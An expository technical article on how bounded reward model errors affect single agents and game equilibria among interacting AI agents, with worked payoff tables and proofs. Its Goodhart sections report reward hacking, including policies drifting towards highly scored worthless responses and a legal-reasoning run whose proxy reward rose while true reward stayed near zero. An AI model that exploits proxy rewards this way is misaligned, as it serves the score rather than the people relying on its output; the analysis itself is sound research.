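# How small reward model errors change the outcomes of interacting AI systems

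## Reward models, games and the error bound for one agent

A reward model is a learned function that scores the outputs or behaviour of an AI system. Developers train the system to score well on it because asking people to judge every output would take too long. The scores are estimates of what people want and are always a little wrong.

Much of the research on reward model errors concerns one agent at a time, where an agent is any system that chooses actions. But AI agents also deal with one another, as when a purchasing agent haggles with a sales agent or two delivery robots meet in a narrow aisle. What each agent achieves then depends on what the others do, and an error in one agent's rewards can change how all of them behave. An error bound that is good enough for one agent may not be good enough for several. To find out whether it is, one needs to know where the errors come from, what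 game theorists mean by a stable outcome, and how much a single agent can lose.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models on human preferences, builds on this. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual statistical model of these choices, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response has a reward r, and the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

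P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the function r that makes the annotators' choices most probable. In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters by gradient steps. Further training then changes the policy, the rule by which the language model chooses its responses, so that they score higher. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to where it started.

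The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the fit. The error is therefore well defined only once this constant is fixed. The *reward error* ε is then the largest gap between an outcome's learned and true reward, over all outcomes.

ε is never zero, because annotators are few, make mistakes and disagree with one another, and because the formula is only a guess about how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that in the related problem of inferring rewards from what people do, a very mild mistake in the assumed model of human behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a small example of how a wrong model of choice can also distort a reward learned from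 comparisons. The learned reward equals, up to a constant, the long-run value of being in each state, so a state that is only useful for getting somewhere good counts as good in itself. The policy that maximises this learned reward earns −1 per step on average, while the best policy earns a positive amount. An ordinary reward model's output gives no warning of such errors. It is a single number and, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, includes no measure of its own uncertainty.

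### Payoff tables and equilibria

A game consists of agents, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each agent at every combination of actions. A game with two agents can be written as a table. Suppose two warehouse robots reach a narrow aisle from opposite ends, and each can go or wait. Each cell lists robot 1's payoff first, then robot 2's.

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | 0, 0 | 1, 0.4 |
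| Robot 1 waits | 0.4, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. One equilibrium here is for robot 1 to go while robot 2 waits. If robot 1 waited instead, its reward would fall from 1 to 0.6, and if robot 2 went instead, its reward would fall from 0.4 to 0. The *equilibrium margin* is the least that any agent loses by deviating alone, which is 0.4 here. It is also an equilibrium for robot 2 to go while robot 1 waits.

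In an *approximate equilibrium* with slack α, no agent can gain more than α by changing only its own strategy. If robot 2 always waits and robot 1 goes 95% of the time, robot 1 could gain 0.02 by always going and robot 2 could gain nothing, so the slack is 0.02. The *Nash gap* is the sum of what each agent could gain this way, which is also 0.02 here. If both robots wait, each could gain 0.4 by going, so the Nash gap is 0.8.

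In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, the agents' actions may depend on a common signal, and no agent gains by committing in advance to one fixed action instead. For example, a traffic light might send either robot through with equal probability. Each robot gets 0.7 on average by obeying the light, and would get 0.5 by always going or by always waiting.

*Welfare* is the sum of the agents' true payoffs. It is 1.4 when one robot goes and the other waits, and 1.2 when both wait. An *externality* is the effect of one agent's action on the true payoffs of others. For example, if robot 1 switches from waiting to going while robot 2 waits, robot 2 loses 0.2, and robot 1's own payoff does not include that loss.

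Many interactions last longer than one move. In a *Markov game*, the agents' joint actions determine the rewards and the next state. For example, a robot that waits now starts the next round with less battery. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ) = 10.

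If scores from reward models replace the true payoffs in the table, the agents and actions stay the same, but the agents play a *learned game* instead of the *true game*.

### Whose reward model

Results about learned games depend on who estimated which payoffs. An operator that owns both robots can estimate all the payoffs, combine them into one learned game and compute both robots' strategies from it. The estimates contain errors, but both strategies are based on the same estimates, so they are at least consistent with each other.

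When the robots instead belong to separate firms, each with its own annotators and reward model, the errors in the two models may be independent. If the robots learn by playing against each other, they then play a game whose payoffs come from two unrelated sources. If each firm works out its robot's strategy beforehand, it has to guess the other firm's reward model, and the two strategies may be incompatible. But assuming independence is optimistic. Hahami and colleagues note earlier findings that reward models trained as an ensemble can share failure modes, and separate firms' models could well share them too if the firms start from the same base model or buy the same preference data.

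One reward model can also serve agents with separate interests. For example, a vendor might train both a buyer's agent and a seller's agent on a single model of good negotiating. An error in that model can push both agents the same way. Better data cannot remove all of the error, either. If a deal is worth 1 to the buyer and 0 to the seller, any single score for it is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

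### What a single agent can lose

Take one agent that makes one choice. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one, and suppose that they differ by at most ε for every action. Call the truly best action a* and the action with the highest learned reward â. Then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − ε ≥ r̂(a*) − ε ≥ r(a*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound, once for each action, and the middle step holds because â has the highest learned reward. So the agent loses at most 2ε. The same argument covers randomised policies, since an average of errors no larger than ε is also no larger than ε. If training ends with a learned reward δ below the best possible, the loss is at most 2ε + δ.

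With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.02, the agent loses at most 0.04. It can lose the full 0.04 if, for example, two actions have true rewards of 0.70 and 0.66 and the reward model gives both 0.68, because the agent may then choose the worse one.

The errors add up over many steps. A fixed policy visits the same states with the same probabilities under either reward function, so its total rewards under the two functions differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). Applying the one-step argument to these totals gives a loss of at most 2ε/(1−γ) for the policy that is best under the learned reward. For ε = 0.02, this bound is 0.4 when γ = 0.9 and 4 when γ = 0.99. The largest possible totals are 10 and 100, respectively, so the bound is 4% of the maximum in both cases.

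The bound ε/(1−γ), where ε is the reward error per step and γ is the discount factor, is the reward part of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Lobel and Parr (2024) derived the tightest possible version of the lemma in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Their formula reduces to ε/(1−γ) when only the rewards are wrong, so a fixed policy's value can be off by that much. Errors in the next-state probabilities are far more damaging. If γ = 0.99, the reward error is 0.02, and the next-state probabilities are also off by a total of 0.02 at each step, the original lemma allows an error of 101 in a policy's value, which is useless on a scale that ends at 100. The tight bound still allows about 51, compared with 2 for reward errors alone.

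The derivation of the 2ε/(1−γ) bound assumes a fixed environment, but in a game each agent's environment includes the other agents. When errors in their reward models change their behavior, the agent's own actions have different consequences, and the derivation no longer applies.

### Average error and largest error

Even for one agent, the bound requires ε to cover the reward model's error on every outcome, including those no annotator saw. The derivation uses only two errors, how far the model overrates â and how far it underrates a*, but nobody knows beforehand which actions â and a* will be. â is also a likely place for a large error, because the agent chose it for its high score.

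*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of reward models, contains 1,865 prompts. For most of them, it checks whether a reward model gives its highest score to the one correct response among four. The best model scored 84.1 out of 100. This score is an average over chosen prompts, so it cannot be used to calculate the model's largest error.

A reward model with a small average error can still make a language model's output much worse. The usual training objective in RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r̂/λ) and rescales. A small λ means a weak penalty for drifting, and so a strong push towards high scores. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this reweighting exponential tilting and shows that it can amplify the errors of a misaligned reward model. Suppose that before training, a language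 model gives ordinary responses 99% of the time, with a true and learned reward of 0.5, and a worthless response 1% of the time, with a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1. The average error is 0.01, half of the 0.02 in the worked example above. At λ = 1, the worthless response becomes slightly more common, at 1.6%. At λ = 0.1, it makes up 60% of the output. At λ = 0.05, it makes up more than 99%, and the true average reward has dropped from 0.495 to about 0.002.

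This is no quirk of one training method. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a lower bound for every algorithm that picks responses with the help of an imperfect reward model. They measure the model's error as a mean square over the responses that a base language model produces, and they measure how well the base model covers good responses with a coefficient C. If the good policy always gives one particular response, and the base model produces it with probability p, then C = 1/p. For any algorithm there is a case in which the loss is at least

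¼ · √(C × mean squared error).

If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.02 and the base model produces a particular good response once in 10,000 tries, the loss can reach at least 0.5. If the largest error were 0.02, the loss could be at most 0.04. These are worst cases, and an actual reward model may not make its errors where they do the most harm, but a low average error cannot rule out the worst cases.

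The same authors analysed best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Drawing more responses raises the chance of including a good one, but also of including a bad one with an inflated score. In their bound, the loss from the second effect grows with the square root of N. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the learned reward remained high. Accuracy did not decline in this way with their own algorithm, which penalises departures from the base model more carefully. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses the same procedure in terms of the largest reward error, and its bound on the loss grows with that error.

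Skalse and Abate observe that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close in the usual squared distance and still rank all policies in opposite order. This happens, for example, when a reward function and its negative are both scaled towards zero. The 2ε bound still holds, because when all rewards are tiny, choosing the worst policy loses little reward in absolute terms. Whether an ε of 0.02 is small therefore depends on how much the true rewards of the options differ. If two actions' true rewards differ by 0.03, a reward model with that ε may rank them the wrong way round.

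### Goodhart effects in training

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The best-known evidence from language model training comes from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found in 2023 that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a stronger reward model, which they used in place of the true reward.

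*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more extreme case from models trained for legal reasoning. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the learned model's proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The run shows how completely the two rewards can diverge, but it is weaker evidence about reward models that start out close to the true reward, because the proxy in this experiment rewarded surface features of the text.

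*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed, imperfect reward that depends only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, the designer can avoid a catastrophic result only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent of limited capability can do well. The theorem depends on these conditions, one of which is that pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill tends to end much worse than doing nothing in particular. The result agrees in direction with the tilting example, in which the reward model stayed the same and only the strength of optimisation changed.

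Not every reward error does harm. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient training, a family of methods that raises the probability of responses with above-average reward. They proved that errors have little effect when they fall on responses the starting policy rarely gives. The longer training runs, the exponentially smaller the probability of those responses must be. Some errors even help. In one of their simulations, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre but likelier one has 0.8, and all others have −1. A policy trained on the true rewards gets stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. If that response is instead scored at −1, an error of 1.8, the policy moves straight to the best one.

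A small uniform error therefore guarantees a small loss but is not necessary for one, and test scores do not reliably predict the loss either. When Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models, scores on their test correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-N sampling. The relationship was much weaker in full reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, and some top-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. Shang and colleagues trained four language models on 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as the ground truth. The correlation between ranking accuracy and true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory. The harm from an error depends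 on the agent's policy and, in a game, also on the other agents' policies.

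## What a small error still guarantees when agents interact

The single-agent bound fails in a game because the other agents may change their behaviour. But a Nash equilibrium only requires that no agent can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. The others are then a fixed part of that agent's environment, so the single-agent argument applies.

### The 2ε transfer theorem

Let uᵢ be agent i's true payoff and ûᵢ its learned payoff, and suppose that the two differ by at most ε at every combination of actions. Suppose also that the strategies σ̂ are a Nash equilibrium of the learned game, and write σ̂₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except agent i. Then for any other strategy sᵢ that agent i might use,

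uᵢ(sᵢ, σ̂₋ᵢ) ≤ ûᵢ(sᵢ, σ̂₋ᵢ) + ε ≤ ûᵢ(σ̂) + ε ≤ uᵢ(σ̂) + 2ε.

The first and third steps use the error bound. The second holds because agent i cannot gain by deviating in the learned game. So no agent can gain more than 2ε by deviating in the true game, which makes σ̂ an approximate equilibrium of that game with slack 2ε. If training ends at an approximate equilibrium of the learned game with slack α, its slack in the true game is at most α + 2ε. The same three steps work for coarse correlated equilibria.

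The proof for agent i uses only agent i's own reward model. If two firms' models have errors of 0.02 and 0.05, the first firm's agent has a slack of at most 0.04, however bad the second firm's model is. But the agents have to reach an equilibrium of the same learned game, for example by training against each other. If each firm computes an equilibrium by itself, the theorem doesn't apply. In the warehouse game, even with perfect reward models, firm 1 might plan for the equilibrium in which robot 1 goes, and firm 2 for the one in which robot 2 goes. Both robots then go and get 0, and each could have gained 0.4 by waiting.

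Swapping the true and learned payoffs in the proof shows that, conversely, every equilibrium of the true game is an approximate equilibrium of the learned game with slack 2ε. It need not be an exact one, so agents that settle on an exact equilibrium of the learned game can miss it. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (*Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, 2003) considered an analyst whose model of a game has slightly wrong payoffs and who doesn't want to overlook any equilibrium of the true game. They in effect advise the analyst to look at all approximate equilibria of the model, which must include the true equilibria.

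They also proved that the bound is tight for strategies without randomisation. If such strategies have a slack below 2ε in the true game, they are an exact equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the true ones by less than ε. In a one-shot game, this other game can be constructed by raising each agent's payoff from its current action by up to ε and lowering its payoffs from the alternatives by the same amount. For example, the slack is 0.4 when both robots wait. If the reward models are off by 0.2, half the slack, they can score this outcome at 0.8 instead of 0.6, and going past a waiting robot at 0.8 instead of 1. Neither robot then gains by going, so both waiting becomes an equilibrium.

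This fails with randomised strategies. Suppose an agent has an action that is worse than its alternative by 1 whatever the others do, and takes that action 2% of the time. The agent's slack is only 0.02, but no reward model with an error of 0.01 could make it behave this way in equilibrium, because the action would still look worse by at least 0.98.

### Markov games and the number of agents

In a discounted Markov game, once the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i faces a single-agent problem with fixed transition probabilities. The total reward of any policy then differs by at most ε/(1−γ) between the learned and true rewards. The three inequalities therefore give a slack of 2ε/(1−γ), the same as the single-agent bound.

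Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan (2021), in *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games*, proved a more general version that also allows for errors in the transition probabilities. They multiply all totals by 1−γ, so that a total lies on the same scale as a single reward. If the next-state probabilities are off by at most δ in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences) and the learned rewards span a range R, the slack is at most

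2ε + 2γδR/(1−γ).

As with a single agent, transition errors can do far more damage than reward errors. The guarantee is therefore useful for agents that train in the real environment or an exact simulator, but may be useless for agents that plan with a learned simulator. Improving the transition estimates takes many samples. When the rewards are known, the number of samples sufficient for each combination of state and joint action grows roughly as 1/((1−γ)α²), where α is the desired slack. Adding agents also multiplies the combinations, since two agents with ten actions each have 100 joint actions in every state and five such agents have 100,000.

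The theorem extends to strategies that depend on everything that has happened so far, which Mailath and colleagues allow. Subramanian and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state. If the learned equilibrium is still an equilibrium after every history, the slack bound also holds after every history, with gains counted from the moment of deviation. The theorem also extends to continuous states, such as a robot's position. *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (2024) shows that, in games with such states, an equilibrium of a finite approximation is an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

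These slacks don't depend on the number of agents, but the Nash gap does, because it adds up what every agent could gain. With n agents, the gap is at most 2nε in a one-shot game and 2nε/(1−γ) in a Markov game. For ε = 0.02, the one-shot bound is 0.08 with two agents and 2 with fifty.

The slack itself grows with n if the agents are trained on the sum of several reward models. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which each agent has its own teacher, who compares pieces of behaviour and judges that agent's contribution. A separate reward model learns from each teacher, and all agents train on the sum of the n models. If each model is off by at most ε, the sum can be off by nε, so any one agent may be able to gain up to 2nε/(1−γ). Adding these gains over all n agents gives a Nash gap of up to 2n²ε/(1−γ). With ten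 agents, ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, each agent's slack can reach 4. These are worst cases. If the models' errors were independent and averaged zero, the error of the sum would typically grow only with the square root of n, but the error from a bias shared by all the teachers would grow in proportion to n.

The result also depends on strong assumptions about cooperation. A teacher must prefer a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change helps the team, and an agent's gain must always outweigh any harm to the others. Both assumptions would fail for agents of competing firms. The step from data to ε also has a gap. The theorem assumes that each model's largest error shrinks as 1/√N with N comparisons, but the finite-data bound it builds on concerns the mean squared error, which can be small even when the error is large somewhere. In the experiments, teams of two or three agents did about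 as well with the learned rewards as with the true ones, but the teachers were scripted rules, and the teams were too small to show how the loss grows with n.

### Errors that shrink to zero

Suppose a developer keeps collecting data, so that the reward error ε goes to zero, and the equilibria of the successive learned games converge to some set of strategies σ. Then σ is an exact equilibrium of the true game. In game theory this is called the *closed-graph property*. The proof for a finite game uses the fact that an agent can gain at most 2ε in the true game by deviating from an equilibrium learned at error ε. This possible gain changes continuously with the probabilities in everyone's strategies, so as ε goes to zero, the possible gain at σ must be zero.

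Even if the learned equilibria don't converge, some subsequence does, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The limit of any convergent subsequence is a true equilibrium, though different subsequences may have different limits. Subramanian and colleagues derive the same property for Markov games. In *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Levine (1986) studied approximating games that also have fewer strategies than the original. They gave a necessary and sufficient condition for an equilibrium of the original game to be a limit of approximate equilibria of the smaller games.

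In games without a fixed end, the property also requires the distant future to matter little. Mailath and colleagues give an example with a single player who can stop at any time t and whose reward for stopping, discounted to the start, is 1 − δ^(2t) for some δ between 0 and 1. Waiting longer is always slightly better, so the player stops later as the permitted slack shrinks. In the limit, the player never stops and gets nothing. Bounded rewards and discounting with a fixed γ below 1 rule this out, because the discounted reward for stopping would eventually shrink.

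The closed-graph property guarantees that limits of learned equilibria are true equilibria, but some true equilibria may not be limits of learned ones. Dilmé (2026) proved a partial converse in *Nash Equilibria as Limits of Equilibria of Nearby Finite Games* for games that may have infinitely many actions, such as all prices in a range. Every equilibrium of such a game is a limit of exact equilibria of finite games whose payoffs get closer and closer to the original ones. But Dilmé chooses the payoff changes to suit the equilibrium, while a reward model's errors depend on its data and training and may push the agents away from that equilibrium.

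### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Such a game has a *value* v. Player 1 has a strategy that secures an average payoff of at least v against any opponent, and player 2 has one that holds player 1 to at most v. Player 1's average payoff is v in every equilibrium.

Suppose player 1's learned payoffs are off by at most ε. A strategy that secures the true game's value v secures at least v − ε under the learned payoffs, so the learned game's value v̂ is at least v − ε. By the same argument with the games swapped, v is at least v̂ − ε, so the two values differ by at most ε. A strategy that is optimal under the learned payoffs secures v̂ there, so under the true payoffs it secures at least v̂ − ε, which is at least v − 2ε.

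This preserves nearly all of the single-agent guarantee. It is stronger than the transfer theorem because it holds against every opponent, including one that follows no equilibrium. The learned strategy may look completely different from the true optimal one, but it can't do much worse. In a discounted Markov game, both bounds are divided by 1−γ. The players also don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play, because player 1's strategy from one equilibrium and player 2's from another also form an equilibrium.

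The guarantee still holds when the players have different reward models, with errors ε₁ and ε₂, even if neither knows the other's model. If each player treats the game as zero-sum under its own model and plays an optimal strategy, player 1 secures at least v − 2ε₁ and player 2 concedes at most v + 2ε₂. With ε₁ = 0.02 and ε₂ = 0.05, player 1's average payoff lies between v − 0.04 and v + 0.10.

If the players instead train against each other, the two models' payoffs no longer sum exactly to zero. The transfer theorem still gives the players slacks of 2ε₁ and 2ε₂ in the true game, and player 1's payoff stays in the same range. But player 1's strategy is less safe against a new opponent. Player 1 gets at least v − 2ε₁ against the old opponent, and a new one can lower this by at most 2ε₂, because the old opponent could not have gained more than that by deviating. In the example, player 1 is guaranteed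 only v − 0.14 against a new opponent.

Few interactions between AI agents are zero-sum. When a purchasing agent and a sales agent haggle over the price of a deal that is sure to go through, one's gain is the other's loss, but if the deal can fall through, both can lose. The result also needs exactly two players. Adding a passive third player who receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs makes any two-player game zero-sum, so three-player zero-sum games can have all the problems of any two-player game.

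### Welfare and the choice of equilibrium

Outside zero-sum games, the transfer theorem limits what an agent could gain by changing its own strategy, but not how much worse off the agent is than in the true equilibrium. Suppose two warehouse robots can each tidy the aisle after using it. Tidying is worth 0.03 to the robot that does it and 0.5 to the other robot. Each robot does better by tidying, whatever the other does, so both tidy in the only equilibrium and each gets 0.53.

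Now consider what happens if the reward models score tidying 0.02 too low and not tidying 0.02 too high. Tidying then seems to lower a robot's reward by 0.01, so both robots stop and get 0. Each could gain 0.03 by tidying alone, which is within the guaranteed slack of 0.04. But each has lost 0.53, and welfare has fallen from 1.06 to 0. Of each robot's loss, 0.03 comes from its own mistake and 0.5 from the other robot's. The theorem bounds only the first part, because the second is an externality.

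Subramanian and colleagues asked whether a learned equilibrium's true payoffs are always close to those of some true equilibrium. They showed this for two-player zero-sum games but did not know whether it holds in general. The tidying game rules out any general bound that depends only on ε. If tidying is worth 0.002 to the robot that does it, an error just above 0.001 is enough to stop both robots from tidying, and each still loses about 0.5.

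The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach when there are several. The aisle game has three, all with zero slack. Robot 1 gets 1 in the equilibrium where it goes first and 0.4 in the one where robot 2 goes first. In the third, each robot goes half the time and gets 0.5 on average, so welfare is 1 instead of 1.4.

### Almost an equilibrium and near an equilibrium

Agents are *almost* in equilibrium if none of them can gain much by deviating. They are *near* an equilibrium if they play every action with a probability close to its probability in some exact equilibrium. The robots that don't tidy are almost in equilibrium, since none can gain more than 0.03 by deviating, but they are as far as possible from the only exact equilibrium, because they tidy with probability 0 instead of 1.

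For a single agent, a policy that differs greatly from the optimal one is harmless if its payoff is almost as high. In a game, the difference matters because the other agents' payoffs also depend on what the agent does.

*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) shows that strategies can have a tiny slack and still be far from any equilibrium, much as a physical system can have almost no net force on it and still be far from its nearest resting point. With three or more agents, there are games with a single equilibrium in which a doubly exponentially small slack still allows strategies at a distance of almost 1 from it. Doubly exponentially small numbers arise from repeated squaring. Squaring ½ ten times gives 2^−1024, which is less than 10^−308, and no reward model will ever be that accurate. In two-agent games, the slack needed to guarantee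 being near an equilibrium can also be very small, but its number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision wanted.

In slides for a talk, Etessami and Yannakakis (2007) sketched a construction that turns a tiny difference into a large one. At equilibrium, one agent takes a certain action with a probability slightly above or slightly below ½, depending on the result of a calculation. Another agent earns a reward for correctly guessing whether the first will take that action. The second agent's best guess switches when the probability crosses ½, although making the other guess barely lowers its expected reward when the probability is that close.

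The calculation can be a sum of square roots. Deciding whether such a sum exceeds a given whole number is hard because the sum and the number can agree to many digits. When Etessami and Yannakakis wrote, it had been an open question since the 1970s whether this problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. They proved that in games with three or more agents, approximating even one probability in an exact equilibrium to within any fixed error below ½ is at least as hard as this problem. So a developer may be able to verify that no agent can gain much by deviating, yet have no practical way to tell how far the agents are from an exact equilibrium.

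This is consistent with the closed-graph property. In any given finite game, a small enough reward error brings the learned equilibria near true ones, but how small it must be depends on the game, and in the worst case it is far smaller than is achievable. Typical games may be less sensitive to reward error than these constructions. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2010 theorem by Doraszelski and Escobar that almost all Markov games have finitely many equilibria, and that equilibria of nearby games approximate each of them. The theorem does not quantify how near the games have to be.

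## How equilibria vanish, appear and jump

In the tidying game, a reward error of 0.02 moved both robots from the best outcome to the worst, although the learned game was almost the same as the true one. We can find where such a jump happens by gradually changing a game's payoffs and tracking its equilibria.

### A small incentive changes sign

Suppose two agents can each cooperate, for example by warning the other of a fault, or defect by keeping quiet. These are the true payoffs, with agent 1's first.

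| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | 0.01, 0.99 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0.99, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating raises an agent's own payoff by 0.01 and the other agent's by 0.99. Cooperation is therefore *dominant*, meaning it is the better action whatever the other agent does. Both agents cooperate in the only equilibrium, and welfare is 2.

Now suppose that both reward models score defecting on a cooperator 0.02 too high and cooperating with a defector 0.02 too low.

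| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 1, 1 | −0.01, 1.01 |
| Agent 1 defects | 1.01, −0.01 | 0, 0 |

Defection is now dominant by 0.01, so both agents defect and welfare falls to 0. If one agent cooperated while its partner defected, it would gain only 0.01 in true reward, which is less than the 0.04 that the single-agent bound allows. A developer who checks each agent's choice against what its partner actually did would therefore find almost nothing wrong.

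A firm with a perfect reward model can also bear the loss. If only agent 1's model has the errors, agent 1 defects and agent 2 cooperates, so agent 1 gets 0.99 and agent 2 gets 0.01. Agent 2 cannot avoid the loss by defecting too, because its payoff would then fall to 0. Firm 1 has little reason to fix its reward model, because it would gain only 0.01.

As in the tidying game, a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean a smaller loss. If we replace 0.01 with η, the true payoffs when only one agent defects are 1 − η and η, the learned payoffs are 1 + η and −η, and the reward error is 2η. Each agent still loses 1, which is 50 times the error when η = 0.01 and 5,000 times the error when η = 0.0001. A single agent making one choice never loses more than twice the error.

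Both tables belong to a family of games in which an agent gains t by cooperating rather than defecting, whatever the other agent does. An agent receives 1 if both cooperate, 1 − t if it defects on a cooperator, t if it cooperates with a defector, and 0 if both defect. The true game has t = 0.01 and the learned game has t = −0.01. When t is positive, the only equilibrium is for both agents to cooperate, and when t is negative, it is for both to defect. At t = 0, an agent's action does not affect its own payoff, so every combination of strategies is an equilibrium and welfare can be anything from 0 to 2.

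### Essential equilibria

This collapse can happen because a player at an equilibrium may have a deviation that gains exactly zero. An arbitrarily small error can make that deviation profitable, and the equilibrium then vanishes. The equilibrium set can therefore lose points suddenly as errors move away from zero, but by the closed-graph property, any new equilibria must start near old ones. *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for a broad class of games whose payoffs depend on a parameter.

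In 1962, Wu and Jiang called equilibria that do not vanish in this way *essential*. An equilibrium is essential if, for any distance d > 0, there is an error size δ > 0 such that every game whose payoffs differ from the original game's by less than δ has an equilibrium within d of the original one. A game is essential if all its equilibria are.

The lecture slides *Computational Game Theory* (Dán, 2025) give an example in which two agents get 1 each if they choose one particular pair of actions and 0 otherwise. Both choosing their other action is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. If each agent's payoff for that second pair falls from 0 to −δ, each gains δ by switching, so this equilibrium vanishes for every positive δ. The equilibrium with payoffs of 1 is essential and survives. A reward error could therefore help these agents by removing the worse equilibrium.

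If a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is essential. *Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games* (2020) derives this for games with a very large population, in which each agent responds to the population's overall behaviour. The same argument works for ordinary finite games. A nearby game has at least one equilibrium, which must lie near the original game's only equilibrium because of the closed-graph property.

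So when t = 0.01, mutual cooperation is essential, even though an error of 0.02 eliminated it. The definition only requires that errors below some size be harmless, and here that size is 0.005. If a reward model scores cooperation too low by e and defection too high by e, the apparent gain from cooperating is 0.01 − 2e, which is positive only when e is below 0.005.

Wu and Jiang proved that almost all finite games are essential. In *Essential equilibrium in normal-form games with perturbed actions and payoffs*, Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl (2018) explain this result using a theorem that M. K. Fort published in 1951. If a set depends on a parameter and cannot suddenly grow, it can suddenly shrink only at exceptional parameter values. Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl extend the result to some games with infinitely many actions and discontinuous payoffs, even if the available actions also change slightly.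 In the cooperation game, t = 0 is an exceptional value. A t drawn at random from an interval would almost never be exactly 0, but it could easily be 0.01.

### Close games with unrelated outcomes

*Equilibrium payoffs of finite games* (Lehrer, Solan and Viossat, 2010) proves that jumps can connect any outcomes, not only the two in the cooperation game. For any two finite games G and G′ with the same number of agents, and any ε > 0, there are two games whose payoffs differ by less than ε, one with exactly the equilibrium payoffs of G and the other with exactly those of G′.

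For two agents, the construction starts by adding a constant to make all payoffs positive and duplicating actions until G and G′ have the same size. In the new game, each agent chooses G or G′ and an action in it. If they choose the same game, they get its payoffs. If they choose different games, agent 2 gets 0, and agent 1 gets what its action would have earned in the game agent 2 chose, plus a small amount c if agent 1 chose G, or minus c if it chose G′.

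Agent 1 therefore earns c more by choosing G, whatever agent 2 does. If c is positive, agent 1 chooses G. Agent 2 gets a positive payoff only by choosing the same game as agent 1, so it chooses G too, and both play an equilibrium of G. If c is negative, agent 1 chooses G′, agent 2 follows, and both play an equilibrium of G′. Changing c from slightly negative to slightly positive therefore replaces all the equilibria of G′ with those of G.

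In the simplest case, G and G′ each have one outcome. Suppose two agents exchange data in format A or B, and agent 1's payoff depends almost entirely on which format agent 2 uses. The true payoffs are as follows.

| | Agent 2 uses A | Agent 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses A | 1, 1 | 0.02, 0 |
| Agent 1 uses B | 0.99, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Format A is better for agent 1 by 0.01 in either column, so both agents use A and each gets 1. If agent 1's reward model scores 0.99 as 1.01 and 0.02 as 0, agent 1 prefers B by 0.01, agent 2 also switches to B, and each gets 0.01. In the cooperation game, an agent's error barely reduced that agent's own reward. Here agent 1 loses nearly all of its reward because agent 2, whose reward model is perfect, responds correctly to agent 1's switch.

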